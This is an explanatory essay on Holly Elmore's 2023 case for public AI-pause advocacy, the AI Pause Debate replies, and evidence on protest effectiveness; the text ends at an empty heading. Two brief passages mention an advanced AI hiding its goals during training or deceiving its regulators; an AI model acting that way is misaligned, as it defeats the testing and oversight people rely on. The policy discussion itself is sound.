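# Holly Elmore's "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public"

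## What the post argued and why it was written

"The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public" is an essay by Holly Elmore, an American activist who trained as an evolutionary biologist. She published it on 20 September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The movement hosted and funded much of the early work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Elmore argued that people worried about AI should campaign in public instead of working only through AI companies and government offices. She also argued that they should campaign for a pause, meaning an indefinite worldwide halt to developing frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time, until it is safe to continue.

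### From the open letter to the debate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and other AI development could continue. Kahn (2023) reported the first signatures a week later in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

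Elmore had heard about AI risk for about ten years without working on it. She had organised EA groups at Harvard from 2014 to 2020, then researched wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. The letter and polls in the following weeks, which found that most Americans favoured a pause, changed her plans. In a July 2023 comment, Elmore (2023) called the letter imperfect but extremely effective, because it had shown that the public would accept both a moratorium and the worry behind it. She was exasperated by effective altruists who still dismissed a moratorium as unrealistic.

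Elmore began her campaign in April 2023, before writing the essay. She left her job, and in July she posted a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. She asked for $85,000 to cover six months, including $50,000 in salary. She wanted to build a large body of non-experts who grasp the main issues and vote and volunteer accordingly, as environmentalism already has. She said she most lacked expertise in machine learning and AI safety. She did not think an organiser needed it because, in her view, the case for waiting did not depend on technical details, with the possible exception of hardware overhang (explained below). Around the same time, she discussed the downsides of a pause and the form it might take with Daniel Filan on his interview podcast.

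Elmore wrote the essay for the AI Pause Debate, which Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised on the Forum. West borrowed the format loosely from Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which several writers answer one another's essays. Eleven people agreed to write, as individuals and not for their employers. The debate opened on 16 September with three posts, in which David Manheim discussed how a pause would work, Nora Belrose discussed its dangers, and Thomas Larsen proposed a policy. The others followed, roughly one a day, and any Forum reader could comment. Some readers of the announcement complained that the debate seemed to treat a pause purely as a technical and economic measure, and asked who would discuss campaigning for one. Elmore replied that she would.

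### The empty half of the spectrum

Elmore starts by distinguishing an inside game from an outside game, as activists in other causes already did. An inside game seeks change from within institutions, by taking a job at an AI company, testing its models with its permission, or advising officials. An outside game puts public pressure on those institutions through protests, petitions and letters from constituents.

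Elmore argued that people in AI safety had played only the inside game, trying to solve the problem themselves through technical research or to influence those building the systems. She thought this had once made sense, because until 2023 the subject was outside the Overton window, the range of positions people can hold in public without being dismissed as extreme. In a later interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said that anyone who raised the danger with a politician could expect to sound crazy and lose influence. She suspected that the field's taste for technical work also drew it to the inside game.

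Elmore thought the AI safety field had kept its old habits even though the Overton window had shifted after ChatGPT. She placed the available tactics on a spectrum, from working inside institutions to pressuring them from outside, and marked the range that the AI safety community found acceptable, which was mostly at the inside end. Effective altruists care a great deal about neglectedness because they ask where one more person or dollar would add most. In most causes, loud campaigners are already at work, so a newcomer adds something quieter. In AI, Elmore wrote in July, loud campaigning was the neglected role. She pointed to abolition, women's suffrage and temperance as causes that advocacy had advanced. She granted that cause and effect are hard to prove in such cases, but with stakes this high and so few people at work, she thought advocacy was worth trying even if it succeeded only a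 little of the time.

She also thought that people playing the inside game underrated its drawbacks. Most people do not expect someone who fears a technology to help build it, so safety staff at AI companies can make the danger look smaller than they believe it is, or make themselves look insincere. Several people had also told Elmore that they avoided displeasing AI companies, for fear that the companies would stop cooperating with their organisation or with ARC, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested frontier models for dangerous abilities. She doubted that tests could be much good if the testers had to keep the companies happy. This part of her case rests on private conversations, so it is hard to tell how widespread the fear was.

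### What public support would bring

Legislators who hear from their constituents find it easier to resist an industry's lobbyists, and advocates with voters behind them have to concede less when a bill is being written. Elmore expected public pressure to influence the companies too. ARC would no longer need to worry about losing access to models, and companies might even beg for an evaluation to relieve the pressure. Campaigns for voluntary safety pledges would also be more effective, since a company gains little from a pledge unless the public is already suspicious of it.

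She then argued that regulation's tendency to slow an industry down, usually considered a drawback, would be a benefit in the case of AI. Her example was the National Environmental Policy Act, the American law that requires federal agencies to document the likely environmental effects of certain projects before going ahead. She wrote that agencies spend an estimated $1 billion a year on these assessments and take 3.4 years on average to complete one. Some experts were saying at the time that AI could become an existential risk within five years, so she thought a delay of a few years would be extremely valuable.

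The 3.4-year figure is real but applies more narrowly than she suggested, because it covers only environmental impact statements, the most demanding kind of review. deWitt and deWitt (2008), in *How Long Does It Take to Prepare an Environmental Impact Statement?*, calculated that average from 2,095 statements that agencies finished between 1998 and 2006. The quickest took 51 days and the slowest more than 18 years. About 99% of reviews take a shorter form, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), and one of those forms took the Department of Transportation 9.6 months on average in recent years. Full statements have also become faster, with a median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, and Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023. On a five-year timeline, the delay could therefore take between about a sixth (9.6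 months) and two-thirds (3.4 years) of the available time.

Elmore described the law as merely requiring people to list possible effects, but a paper for the Regulatory Transparency Project, a critic of the law run by the conservative Federalist Society, attributes most of the delay to the courts. In 1981 officials expected most statements to take a year or less. Judges then demanded more and more analysis, and opponents of projects filed roughly 100 lawsuits a year, winning or settling on useful terms in about half of those from 2001 to 2011. If that account is right, an AI version of the law would probably not slow anyone by years unless outsiders could sue.

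### The lesson from animal advocacy

Elmore took her model of how the two games fit together from animal welfare, her former field. The Humane League runs campaigns to make food companies treat farmed animals better, for example by giving them larger cages. Several people had told her they wanted "a Humane League for AI" as a better alternative to the public advocacy she proposed. She answered that the Humane League itself holds protests, and that more radical groups work on the same issue. If the Humane League did not draw attention to conditions on farms, a group such as Direct Action Everywhere might break in at night, take some animals away and film the rest. A company that knows this has a good reason to sign the Humane League's pledge.

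Her other example was Tyson Foods, a large American meat producer. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, celebrated Tyson's investment in a start-up working on "clean meat", grown from animal cells. At the same time, the Humane League was targeting Tyson on social media. Elmore saw no sign that praise from one part of the movement and attacks from another had ruined either group's efforts.

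Outsiders can help insiders in two ways. The first is bargaining, in which outsiders create consequences for refusing and insiders offer a way to avoid them. The second is contrast, in which a demand for a complete halt makes compulsory testing or licensing look moderate. Researchers call the influence of a movement's more extreme members on its moderates a radical flank effect, and it can be harmful as well as helpful.

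Since April, people had been warning Elmore that hostile activists could lead AI companies to shut out the whole safety community, or that clumsy newcomers could upset delicate relationships in Washington. She agreed that this could happen. But she thought one member's conduct had counted against everyone mainly when the community was small and its ideas were fringe, and that the danger was shrinking as more people formed their own opinions about AI. She also thought the newcomers were about where Washington's AI insiders had been five years earlier. All of this draws on her experience among animal advocates, and she did not measure how often radical groups help or hurt moderate ones.

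Elmore also saw practical advantages in advocacy. It needs different skills from technical research, so it could bring in people who would otherwise do nothing about AI (she counted herself among them). It costs little, and it can start before anyone has drafted a policy, because legislators will rewrite the wording of any law that activists propose, and the activists' job is to show popular support for its aims. She also felt it was wrong to keep a warning from the public, and she hoped a new kind of work would cheer up a community close to despair over the technical problem.

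### Why the message should be "pause"

The debaters used the word "pause" for several different policies, which the blogger Scott Alexander later distinguished in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. A simple pause lasts a fixed time, such as the six months proposed in the open letter. A surgical pause begins just before AI becomes dangerous and lasts about as long as the leading developers can wait without losing their lead. A regulatory pause continues until governments have a system for vetting new models. A total stop has no scheduled end.

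Alexander treated the total stop as the backdrop to Elmore's essay. She wrote to him that most pause campaigners want a long halt, during which researchers might solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) or governments might set effective rules. If alignment proved impossible, people would at least still be alive. Her halt would therefore last until one of those conditions was met, with no set end date. She told The Inside View that fifty years without progress would make the case for stopping altogether clearer.

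Elmore thought "Align AI" was a hopeless slogan because alignment is a subtle idea and small misunderstandings of it could produce bad policy. "Regulate AI" is easy to say but could mean almost anything. "Pause AI" is short, and she thought it was hard to misread in a harmful way. She assumed activists would have little control over how politicians interpreted their message, so she wanted one that would do little damage if garbled. Some alignment proposals involve building more capable systems to study them, and a distorted version could become an argument for faster development. She also liked that a pause would give people with different worries a reason to join, since it would keep job losses, misinformation, AI weapons and the risk of extinction from getting worse.

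Elmore's main goal behind the slogan was to shift the burden of proof. She thought companies could carry on until critics proved their systems dangerous, when the companies should have to prove safety first. In the Manifund proposal, she had already written that the public was asking whether it had any right to interfere with AI progress, and that she wanted it to ask why developers should proceed before showing that their product would be safe. The Future of Life Institute letter included a similar standard, that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, but it paired this with a request for a six-month pause. Elmore set no time limit and wanted the pause to last until developers met the standard.

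Elmore expected the shift to change how people felt about restrictions, because people mind losing something more than never having had it. If they think advanced AI is already on its way, any limit feels like a loss, but if they start from a world without it, developers have to make the case for building it. Elmore therefore thought a campaign for a pause could do good even if it never achieved one, because licensing or strict monitoring would be easier to pass once voters saw AI development as risky.

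### Chips, overhang and timing

Elmore thought a pause was feasible because frontier training required enormous computing power, Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, and only a few developers had the resources to try. Regulators would therefore have few places to watch. She did not expect this to last, which she treated as a reason to start soon, while a halt could still slow the changes that would make enforcement harder.

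Elmore took hardware overhang more seriously than any other objection to a pause. This is a build-up of unused computing power or better training methods during a halt, which could make progress jump when the halt ends. In Alexander's version, in Astral Codex Ten, chips keep getting faster and cheaper while nobody trains large models on them. Elmore concentrated on methods. Suppose, for illustration, that governments cap the computing power of any training run for three years, and that researchers double what a given amount of it can achieve every year. By the end, a run at the cap does what once took eight times the computing power. If governments then lift the cap and a company trains on ten times the capped amount, it gets a further tenfold increase in a single step, with methods that nobody has tried at that size. Elmore feared that such a run might unexpectedly produce a superintelligence,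 an AI far beyond human ability, with goals of its own.

Elmore conceded that the danger from overhang could conceivably be great enough to make a pause a mistake. As one remedy, she mentioned a "moving bright line", a term from the researcher Jaime Sevilla for a cap that rises in small scheduled steps. Tighter control of chip production or a better understanding of training might also help. On balance she expected a pause to buy more time for alignment research and for dealing with overhang itself, though she put no numbers on either side of that judgement.

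Other people in AI safety accepted the idea of a pause but wanted a "surgical" one, timed just before superintelligence, when researchers could study the systems most like the dangerous ones. Elmore gave three reasons against waiting. First, nobody knows when that point will come. Second, a pause that late would be precarious, because the first developer to break it might build a superintelligence, so it is better to stop with some margin. Third, winning support for a pause takes an unknown amount of time, which makes it risky to aim for a precise date. She told The Inside View that the plan was like braking just before a cliff that no one can see, and that anyone who could locate the cliff would already have solved much of the problem. Alexander, who was more sympathetic to a surgical pause, acknowledged the same uncertainty about timing.

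Elmore also opposed waiting for a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that would rouse the public. She agreed that campaigning would be easier after one, but argued that lasting movements depend on people who have organised beforehand and can respond when the moment comes. She also thought a large disaster might come without a smaller one first.

### The predictions

Elmore attached no dates or probabilities to her forecasts. Some concerned what advocacy would do:

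- Campaigning could lead to an actual pause. Politicians would notice polls, letters, calls and protests and see pause proposals as safer bets, while some officials and voters would come to support a pause outright.
- Demands for a pause would move the Overton window and help other measures against extreme risks, including alternatives to a pause.
- As the burden of proof shifted, licensing, monitoring and costly regulation would become more realistic. Companies might voluntarily adopt stronger safety measures to protect their image and please regulators.
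- Public attention could politicise AI risk. In her "nightmare scenario", Donald Trump says he wants to "Pause AI", the phrase becomes a partisan badge overnight, and his opponents drift towards supporting faster development. A broad coalition would reduce this risk without removing it.

She expected AI to become politicised whether or not the safety community campaigned. Her other forecasts described what would follow if that community stayed with technical research and quiet attempts to gain influence in government:

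- AI companies would control the narrative. The public would still hear political messages about AI, from the industry or from politicians serving their own interests.
- Effective altruists would become more entrenched in strategies that help AI companies, and much of the influence they hoped for in return would never appear.
- They would go on entrusting much of their alignment work to companies racing one another, despite suspecting that too little time remained for it to succeed.
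- It might be too late to start a pause later, even if more effective altruists came to want one, because the issue had become too political or the companies had become too involved in their own regulation.
- Society would become "entangled" with advanced AI and enjoy using it, so people would be less willing to pause even if the danger were clearer.

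## How other participants answered

Early readers liked the essay. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page lists it with 263 points, a score based on readers' votes, against 141 for Nora Belrose's essay opposing a pause. Many of the 58 comments on Elmore's essay praised it. The critical ones mostly concerned campaigning or the burden of proof, while the other debaters wrote more about the pause itself. Whether a pause is a good idea and whether to campaign for one are separate questions, because campaigners could spoil a good proposal or, by supporting a bad one, make better regulation possible.

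### Whether to campaign

One commenter thought Elmore had passed too quickly over the danger of politicising AI. They argued that politicisation comes in degrees and in many forms, some of which would still let legislators discuss extreme risks sanely. They also pointed to progress that could be lost. Congress was producing sensible-sounding, bipartisan work, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had raised the risk of extinction before the European Parliament, and Britain was preparing its AI Safety Summit. The commenter asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk that May if protests had begun half a year earlier.

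Nobody can answer that, but the general point still holds. Elmore's defence was that AI would become politicised with or without safety advocates. Even if she was right, their campaigning could cause a political split sooner or make it deeper.

Elmore had also written that animal advocates seldom worry about radicals discrediting everyone else. Two commenters with experience of animal advocacy disagreed, relying on anecdotes as Elmore had. One, who campaigned for a ban on fur farming, said that acquaintances often began by objecting to "our" tactics, meaning putting paint on fur coats and letting animals out of cages, which the commenter's organisation had never done. The same person expected AI campaigners to have an easier time, because the obvious losers from a pause would be a few very rich companies. The other commenter had met people who would not listen to arguments about animal welfare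 after vegans had sworn at them.

The second of these commenters also thought Elmore had conflated two things, in this case outside pressure and hostility. Her examples of the outside game included confrontational advocacy and radical stunts, but the commenter argued that outside pressure need not be hostile. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech appealed to brotherhood, and Malcolm X mocked the march at which King gave it. The commenter guessed that King had done far more good than Malcolm X. The commenter also argued that hostility makes people tense and debate worse, and that a movement can turn from considerate to confrontational more easily than it can turn back. The commenter cited a 2018 study by Simpson and colleagues, which suggests that violent protesters lose support because they look unreasonable. That study concerned violence, so it is weaker evidence about protest that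 is merely rude.

Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be thrilled if they kept working. But she thought hostility sometimes works where nothing else does. In her view, people who say they hate PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative campaigns, often move towards its position and then forget they ever held another. She ruled out violence absolutely. She also wanted people to see what AI companies were doing as "hostile, aggressive, and reckless". Another participant objected that this was no longer bland advocacy and worried that she would soon lose patience with the considerate kind. The commenter who had contrasted King with Malcolm X still guessed that PETA did more harm than good, but admitted to being no expert. Both sides had little more than impressions of PETA to go on. The commenter proposed an experiment that would show people considerate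 and confrontational AI protests and measure how their attitudes changed.

Another commenter asked why campaigners should appeal to the public, when polls already showed support for going slowly, instead of speaking to policymakers directly or lobbying the industry to soften its opposition. Some replied that people who agree with a pollster may not vote on the issue. Others said that a call to a senator carries more weight when the senator can also see a protest outside. Elmore added that public support can fade, and that the industry would keep opposing restrictions for the foreseeable future.

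PauseAI Global, an international campaign group separate from the American one that Elmore later founded, gave a fuller answer in 2026. It described a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and none of her voters has written to her about it. The group compared her to a fund manager, whose clients forgive losses when the whole market falls but leave if the manager alone loses money on an unusual bet. Visible concern among voters makes acting less risky for the politician because she is less isolated. The group said it had seen this in February, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

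One politician's remark is weak evidence, especially in an appeal for donations, and asking for public support can also be a polite way to avoid a commitment. PauseAI Global acknowledged that governments had agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. It argued that AI is different because companies and states have much more to gain from continuing to develop it. That seems reasonable to me, but it supports campaigning alongside briefings, not instead of them.

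### Slogans, honesty and the public

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. He had attended one of Elmore's protests with a sign that read "Careful Now", because he could not think of anything else short enough that he fully endorsed. In October 2023 a user of the discussion site LessWrong brought him and Elmore together. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, the two of them and jacobjacob discussed why people like Miles recoil from activism.

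Elmore answered that a slogan can be true without being specific. She said "Pause AI" doesn't teach people a detailed policy, but it does tell them that some people think AI is dangerous and that there is something they can support. Miles pointed out that people might also take it as a call to stop all AI, including narrow systems that could save lives. Elmore replied that she thought she did mean a pause on both development and deployment. Her essay had asked only for a halt to developing frontier models, so even she gave the slogan a broader meaning, which weakens her claim that it is hard to misread.

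Miles and Elmore also disagreed about her hope of uniting people with different worries. Miles thought that if campaigners give three arguments, opponents will answer the weakest and appear to win. He wanted to separate the danger of AI that pursues its own goals from familiar complaints about technology, many of which had turned out to be wrong. Elmore accepted that this matters in an argument but did not know whether it matters in a campaign.

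By the end Miles was convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing, but not that campaigning for a pause would make the world better. He found politics so chaotic that he could not tell whether an action would help or hurt. Elmore mentioned a fellow protest organiser who was unsure about a pause but more confident about advocating one. Miles also suspected that technology does more than activism to bring about change, as reliable birth control did for women. Elmore largely agreed, but thought the question was whether advocacy could gain time now. Miles said he still did not want to campaign himself, but now wanted somebody to.

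Three years later, some people still feared what the public might do. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, wrote that some of her acquaintances treat the public like a "wild and crazy god" that might awaken with unpredictable results. Grace, an AI researcher who wants to tell the public about the harms of unchecked development, thought involving the public was not very dangerous. She also argued that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules will very often just slow things down. If she is right, a clumsy public campaign is a tolerable risk. But this depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and it doesn't address the possibility that a campaign turns half the electorate against regulation.

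### Who has to prove what

The longest argument under Elmore's essay was about her main goal, to put the burden of proof on AI companies. Matthew Barnett, another debater, asked why she called this the burden's "rightful place". He wrote that societies through most of history let inventors do more or less as they liked and imposed controls after they had seen the harm, as with DDT, PCBs, leaded petrol and asbestos. Even for medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't require proof of safety until 1938.

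Barnett could not think of any technology that had waited for democratic approval, and he doubted that the public would judge well. In almost all of 20 countries surveyed, more people thought genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite decades of research and a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. He wanted targeted rules once the harms were clearer and stressed that he was not against regulation, but he was sceptical that OpenAI should have to prove GPT-5 safe before releasing it.

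David Manheim, who had opened the debate, replied that the companies know their systems best and are best able to test them, so excusing them from testing creates a terrible incentive. He wrote that for roughly half a century Western countries have expected makers to ensure that houses, bridges, electronics and toys are safe, and that most countries license engineers. Barnett answered that those rules rested on decades of experience with the products. Manheim said that modern engineers are supposed to identify risks before they build, and that failing to do so is an engineering failure. Courts can also hold producers liable for ignoring a known danger before a regulator acts. He thought it perverse to protect innovation in AI by copying the way governments regulated long ago.

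Another commenter compared Barnett's position to asking someone to prove that transporting dragons differs from transporting other livestock. Barnett replied that dragons fly and breathe fire, so anyone worried about them has already met the burden of proof. He thought the arguments about AI were still mostly abstract, and that such arguments have a poor record.

One participant then proposed a compromise in which critics would have to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and each developer would then have to show that its own system is safe. Surveys of experts suggested that critics had already done their part. Similarly, once physicists had made the theoretical case that nuclear weapons were dangerous, nobody should have had to wait for Hiroshima before asking their makers to prevent accidents.

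Barnett said this made sense, but thought it favoured an "FDA for new AIs" over a pause, since a pause seems to require proof that AI in general can be safe. Manheim pointed out that Elmore wanted a moratorium "until it is safe to proceed", so a developer with good enough evidence could go ahead, much as a drug company can. On that reading, her pause differs little from a strict licensing system, and she had already said she would welcome licensing.

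Barnett's history shows that Elmore was asking for something unusual, but not that waiting for harm is wise when the first serious harm might be irreversible. The compromise meets most of his objection but leaves open what would count as proof. Elmore told Miles that she was not sure there was any safe way to find out whether highly capable AI is safe. Miles said that no system would ever carry zero risk, so somebody would have to decide how much risk the benefits justify. Elmore thought advocates could avoid that question because most people are cautious about such things. But a regulator would have to answer it, and if no evidence would ever be enough, requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban.

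### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) put the burden of proof on advocates of a pause, because governments do not pause most new technologies. Belrose argued that researchers make AI safe by trial and error, observing what a model does and correcting it. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align fairly well. Before 2020, researchers had no powerful models to study and produced mostly theory, much of which Belrose thought had misled the field.

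Belrose's other main worry was hardware overhang. If chips kept doubling in performance per dollar every two and a half years, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years of a pause and 256 times faster after twenty. Ending the pause all at once would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. Elmore had suggested raising the cap on computing power in small scheduled steps. Belrose thought a gradual exit would help but could not remove the problem, since the computing power developers could legally use would still grow faster than without a pause. Belrose also thought governments were unlikely to follow a careful schedule.

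Belrose thought governments were unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause, because each country could gain so much by refusing or cheating, and that a pause in only some countries would drive the least cautious researchers abroad or underground. Some supporters called a national pause a stopgap until an international agreement was ready. In the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose asked whether a national pause would be worse than nothing if that agreement never came. Belrose also feared that the machinery needed to enforce a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

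The objection that a pause would leave researchers stuck with GPT-4 applied to a pause in 2023. A pause that began now would leave them with far stronger models. Even at the time, the few alignment researchers whom Scott Alexander had asked said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. The objections about overhang and about countries that refuse to join have not weakened with time in the same way. Other debaters doubted Belrose's optimism because a model that behaves well in training might be hiding different goals.

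In his essay, Barnett asked what "indefinite" would mean in practice. Some moratoria end quickly, like the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, while others become lasting bans, like the one on above-ground nuclear tests. He thought an indefinite pause on AI would either collapse and release the overhang, or require ever harsher enforcement, because a ban in the United States achieves little if a company can train its model in Switzerland. When a commenter objected that campaigning for a generic pause need not carry much risk of totalitarianism, Barnett called that reasonable. He said he was mainly arguing against an indefinite pause and that a brief one might even do some good.

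Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or do not keep to them, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban that interfered with their laptops. Grace thought that if people stopped AI development, they would probably not wait an extremely long time to restart it. She compared the fear that they would to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they never get warm again. Elmore told Miles that she, too, expected any pause to end eventually unless society collapsed for other reasons. These replies make an eternal ban look unlikely, but they do not address Barnett's other possibility, a pause that breaks down at a bad moment.

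An anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for conditional pauses, which begin only when some agreed condition is met. Alexander connected this with the surgical pause, which a leading company could in theory carry out alone by using its lead to do safety work. Elmore's objection, that nobody can identify the right moment in advance, applies to any condition that tests might detect too late. One advantage of a condition is that companies can accept it before they agree on how close the danger is.

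Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, took the position closest to Elmore's. He agreed with Manheim that the world urgently needed a pause on large training runs, through an agreement among many countries. Alexander explained that the case for a total stop is strongest for people who expect an advanced AI to deceive its regulators or to be dangerous even during testing, because a licensing agency could not protect against such an AI. Even so, better chips and methods would eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Alexander tried a forecasting tool that put transformative AI at 2040, and restricting developers' computing power as much as the tool allowed delayed the date only to 2070.

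### Alexander's verdict and Elmore's complaint

Alexander published his summary in Astral Codex Ten in October 2023. He thought the participants had debated each other too little, since most "posted their manifesto and went home". He made an exception for the comments under Belrose's essay, though Barnett and Manheim also debated each other under Elmore's. Manheim similarly concluded that many opponents had argued against something other than what supporters were proposing, and that most of the disagreement was about what would happen, not about values. People opposed a pause if they expected alignment to go well and wanted one if they expected it to go badly.

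Alexander was willing to try a surgical pause, or one that lasted until regulators were ready. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. But he also thought that without AI, humanity was more likely than not to be dead or in steep decline within a century, perhaps because of engineered diseases or failing institutions. A very long pause therefore seemed dangerous to him too.

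Elmore emailed Alexander to say that he had taken AI development too much as the default. She wanted him to consider that nobody may ever solve alignment, especially since he expected civilisation to decline without AI. Her complaint was partly fair, because Alexander mostly judged each kind of pause by whether it would help people build AI safely later, and said little about what to do if they never could. But he had given a reason for wanting AI rather than simply assuming it must come. Anyone who shares his forecast of decline without AI has to weigh that danger against the danger that alignment is never solved.

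## What history, polls and elections show

In 2023 both Elmore and her critics argued mostly from experience and anecdote. More evidence is available now, including experiments on protest and three years of polls and events, though little of it concerns AI campaigns directly.

### Winning campaigns

Elmore drew on American history for evidence that advocacy can work. She thought abolitionists such as Harriet Beecher Stowe and Frederick Douglass had strengthened the will to end slavery. She pointed to the National Woman's Party, which pressed President Wilson and Congress to give women the vote, and to the temperance movement, which brought about Prohibition. She also linked Mothers Against Drunk Driving to the stigma against drunk driving and the legal drinking age of 21.

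All of these campaigns got what they wanted, which is partly why people remember them. Elmore's examples don't show how often advocacy works, because that would require counting the failures too. For example, millions of people marched against invading Iraq in February 2003, and the invasion began a month later. The examples do support her weaker claim that advocacy sometimes helps and is worth trying when the stakes are high. Prohibition is an awkward example, though, because Americans repealed it after 13 years.

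Charlie Harrison, who had joined several AI protests, looked for a closer parallel in European campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops. There, too, powerful companies were selling a profitable technology that had not yet caused an obvious disaster. For *Go Mobilize* (2023), Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six expert historians. In the mid-1980s, most Europeans hardly knew what genetic modification was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. A de facto moratorium on new approvals lasted from 1999 to 2002.

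The protests were small, and Harrison found none in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Campaigners benefited from events outside their control, including the cloning of Dolly the sheep and an outbreak of mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with GM food. Harrison thought they could exploit these events partly because they had been organising since the 1980s. This supports Elmore's argument against waiting for a warning shot. The case also shows that protesters can win when most scientists think they are wrong, so their success doesn't show whether a pause is wise.

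GM campaigners also benefited from having green parties in several governments and from each country's power to set its own rules. Harrison thought AI campaigners lacked such allies and would therefore struggle to win even a temporary American pause within about five years. AI campaigners have more allies now. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI.

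In a companion study, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Harrison challenged the idea that societies never refuse a powerful technology. Harrison estimated how far protest had raised the chance of several past restraints:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
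| Europe's moratorium on new GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

These are informed guesses, each based on a few hours' reading. Harrison's original formula exaggerated the effect of protests by treating an outcome as certain once people had protested. Harrison changed the definition after a commenter noticed this. Choosing cases where somebody had held a technology back also repeats the problem with Elmore's examples. Another commenter objected that AI companies could spend far more on lobbying, and that governments see AI as uniquely important to competitiveness. Harrison disputed the first point but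 agreed that AI matters more strategically than the technologies in the table. Harrison expected that, for now, AI protests would be more likely to raise awareness than to achieve a pause.

### Experiments on protest

Historians can't observe the same campaign with and without its radicals, but experiments can make a similar comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the radical flank effect on 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about climate. Participants read about a group whose aims and methods the researchers varied, then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the animal rights experiment, the radical methods included blocking the offices of meat producers and dousing streets with blood. Average support for the moderate group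 was roughly 5% higher in both experiments when the first group used radical methods.

Radical aims did not produce the same effect as radical methods. This is a problem for Elmore's argument that demanding a complete halt makes licensing look moderate, because a halt is a radical aim that she mostly pursues by ordinary methods. The results fit her story about the Humane League better, since the more radical activists in that story break into farms. The group using radical methods itself lost support. The researchers acknowledged that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside an experiment, opponents can also try to blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

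A real campaign gave a similar result. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, staged disruptive protests in 2022. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% in a poll just before the protests to 53.7% in one just after. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in the finding, and something other than the protests may have caused the rise.

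A larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no such benefit. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 French people one of several protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Extreme protests did not raise support for a moderate group, and they reduced support for the group responsible and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, with larger losses for more extreme protests.

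Other studies found less damage to the cause. In a survey experiment by Joly, people disliked protesters who obstructed others but did not significantly change their views of the protesters' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reported similar results from two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme tactics fairly reliably hurt the group that uses them, but researchers disagree about whether the tactics help moderates or harm the cause.

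The study that a commenter cited against Elmore in 2023 was about violence. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018) gave each of 800 people one of four news stories about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters, in which one side, the other, both or neither was violent. When only the anti-racists were violent, readers found them less reasonable and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. White nationalists lost nothing overall by being violent, probably because most readers already thought badly of them. An AI campaign that most people regard as reasonable would therefore have a lot to lose from violence, which Elmore rules out.

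### What people tell pollsters

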